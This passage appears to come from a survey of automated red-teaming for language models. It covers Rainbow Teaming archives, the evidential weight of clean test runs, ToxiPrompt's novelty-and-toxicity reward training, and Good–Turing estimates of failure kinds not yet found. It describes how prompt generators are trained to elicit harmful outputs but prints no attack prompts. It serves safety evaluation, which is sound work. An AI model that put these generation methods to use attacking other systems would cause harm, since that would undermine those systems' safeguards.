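An archive represents every listed kind of failure equally, regardless of how likely it is under a prior or how many prompts belong to it. An easy topic therefore can't crowd out the others, as it can in a Boltzmann distribution. But a kind of failure that nobody put in the table isn't counted, and the search isn't rewarded for finding it. Each cell also keeps very few prompts, so Kwon and colleagues had to combine runs with several random seeds to get 1,024.

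Their results for Rainbow Teaming are hard to interpret. They report that its success rate fell from 66% to 2.3% when ShieldGemma replaced Llama-Guard as the judge, and they attribute the drop to the way the method reuses a successful pattern on other topics. But if the count of 38 successes is right, the rate with Llama-Guard was only 3.7%, and changing the judge made little difference.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a preset list. Its coverage score is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the search finds a vulnerability, and this score must reach a minimum. Experts audit a sample to estimate the share of false positives. With only six categories, a search can get a full score and still leave large gaps within each one.

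An empty cell or category is evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found a failure there. Kaur (2026), who works at the security firm APIsec, makes this precise in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let $q_1$ be the chance that one run of the search finds a failure if the system has an elevated risk, and $q_0$ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the odds of elevated risk change by a factor of

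$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a single clean run divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. If both are 0.9, a clean run leaves the odds unchanged, even though the search almost always succeeds. If 520 fixed prompts each trigger the failure with probability 0.001 under elevated risk and 0.0005 under acceptable risk, a clean result lowers the odds by only 23%. These values of $q$ are illustrative. To estimate them for a real generator, a developer would have to run it against systems known to have the failure and systems known not to have it.

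### ToxiPrompt

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, EACL 2026) uses diversity measures in its training objective. The generator is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a small set of extra trainable weights, and training has two stages.

The first stage ignores the target's answers and trains only for novelty:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = a\cdot\text{semantic}(x) + (1-a)\cdot\text{lexical}(x).$$

Semantic diversity is the prompt's average cosine distance from the rest of the batch. Lexical diversity combines one minus self-BLEU with the variety of words inside the prompt. An entropy bonus encourages exploration. A text diffusion model then paraphrases the best prompts and keeps the most novel versions.

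The second stage adds harm. The target answers each prompt several times, and the reward uses the most toxic answer, measured against a threshold that rises during training. Novelty still counts towards the reward. A forward KL penalty keeps the generator close to a frozen reference model, and its weight falls over time. To choose the final version, Lee and Lee use the harmonic mean of diversity $D$ and toxicity $H$, $2DH/(D+H)$, which is low if either one is low. They report these results, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the target and one minus self-BLEU as the diversity:

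| Method | Harmonic mean | Toxicity | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiPrompt | 0.779 | 0.651 | 0.030 | 0.946 |
| CALM | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.444 |
| GFlowNet, two stages | 0.567 | 0.568 | 0.433 | 0.405 |
| Gradient-based | 0.524 | 0.467 | 0.403 | 0.650 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.244 | 0.158 | 0.466 | 0.341 |

ToxiPrompt leads on every measure, but the comparison favours it. Self-BLEU is part of its training reward, and paraphrasing lowers self-BLEU without adding a new kind of failure. The table has no measure of diversity in meaning, although Lee and Lee use one in training. The harmonic mean combines two averages over the whole set, so it doesn't show whether the toxic prompts are the varied ones. Some of the variety may also come from the more than 18,000 human-written attacks that ToxiPrompt starts from. Perspective, a tool for detecting abusive language, scores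 the toxicity and may rate a polite answer with dangerous instructions as harmless.

### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

Ecologists who want to know how many species they have missed look at how many they have seen only once. If nearly every animal in a sample belongs to a familiar species, few new ones are likely to turn up. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the *missing mass*, the probability that the next observation belongs to an unseen kind, is

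$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ the number of observations. A related estimator, *Chao2*, gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds. In *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as the discovery of species, it has the form

$$\hat S = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

with $f_2$ the number of kinds seen exactly twice. Suppose 1,000 successful prompts form 100 clusters, 40 with a single prompt and 20 with two. The estimated chance that the next success is of a new kind is 4%, and the estimated total is at least 140 kinds. So even when new kinds have become rare in the output, a test set can lack more than a quarter of them.

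Kwon and colleagues don't report such estimates, but some can be calculated from their greedy cluster counts. Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes in 78 clusters must be one pair and 77 single prompts, so the estimated missing mass is 97%. Chao2 gives about 3,000 kinds, but that number is nearly meaningless because it depends on a single pair. Stable-GFlowNet's 976 successes in 107 clusters include at most 106 single prompts, so its estimated missing mass is at most 11%. For the earlier GFlowNet, it is at most 1.5%.

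By this estimate, the earlier GFlowNet had found nearly everything, yet Stable-GFlowNet found several times as many clusters on the same target. The estimate applies only to the distribution that was sampled, which here is the generator's own output, so a generator that has collapsed to one prompt has a missing mass of zero. A low value shows that drawing more prompts from the same generator would waste queries, but it gives no information about failures that the generator rarely produces.

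The estimate also needs independent samples, so it doesn't apply to an archive or to DREAM's adjusted sampling, where each prompt depends on earlier ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% probability, the estimate from 1,000 independent samples is within 0.16 of the true value. That margin is larger than the estimate for Stable-GFlowNet. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which tracks missing mass on several benchmarks, notes that leaving paraphrases unmerged inflates $f_1$ and hence the estimate. A judge's false alarms would also inflate both.

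If the samples come from ordinary use instead of a generator, the missing mass is the chance that a user's next prompt leads to a new kind of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate an upper limit for this chance in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The developer runs the system on tasks drawn from expected use and records whether each output contains a new kind of failure. The definition of "new" is flexible; for example, a failure might count as new if none of the developer's existing fixes would have prevented it.

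The limit comes from an imaginary bet that new failures are rarer than some value $u$. In the simplest version, the stake is multiplied by $1+u$ after each session without a new failure and by $u$ after each session with one. If the missing mass is $u$ or more, the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large gain is evidence that the missing mass is below $u$. With $u = 0.01$, 301 consecutive sessions without a new failure multiply the stake by 20, which gives 95% confidence that the missing mass is below 1%. Li, Hays and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times, because early sessions usually produce many new failures. Their limit stays valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary confidence limit becomes invalid if the developer checks it repeatedly and stops when the result looks good. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their limits were tighter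 than those based on Good–Turing.

They also cite 2026 work by Pal and colleagues that applies the Good–Turing estimate, a species-counting method, directly to AI evaluation. The papers on DREAM and the three GFlowNet methods don't use species counting for their generators' prompts.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead calculates how common a new type of failure has to be for an audit to catch it. It assumes the auditors notice any type that appears at least ten times in the sample, and it sets a maximum number of new types. With a maximum of 20 types and an overall error probability of 5%, a type has to be common enough to appear about 21 times on average. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that is one conversation in roughly 4,700, and the audit may miss anything rarer.
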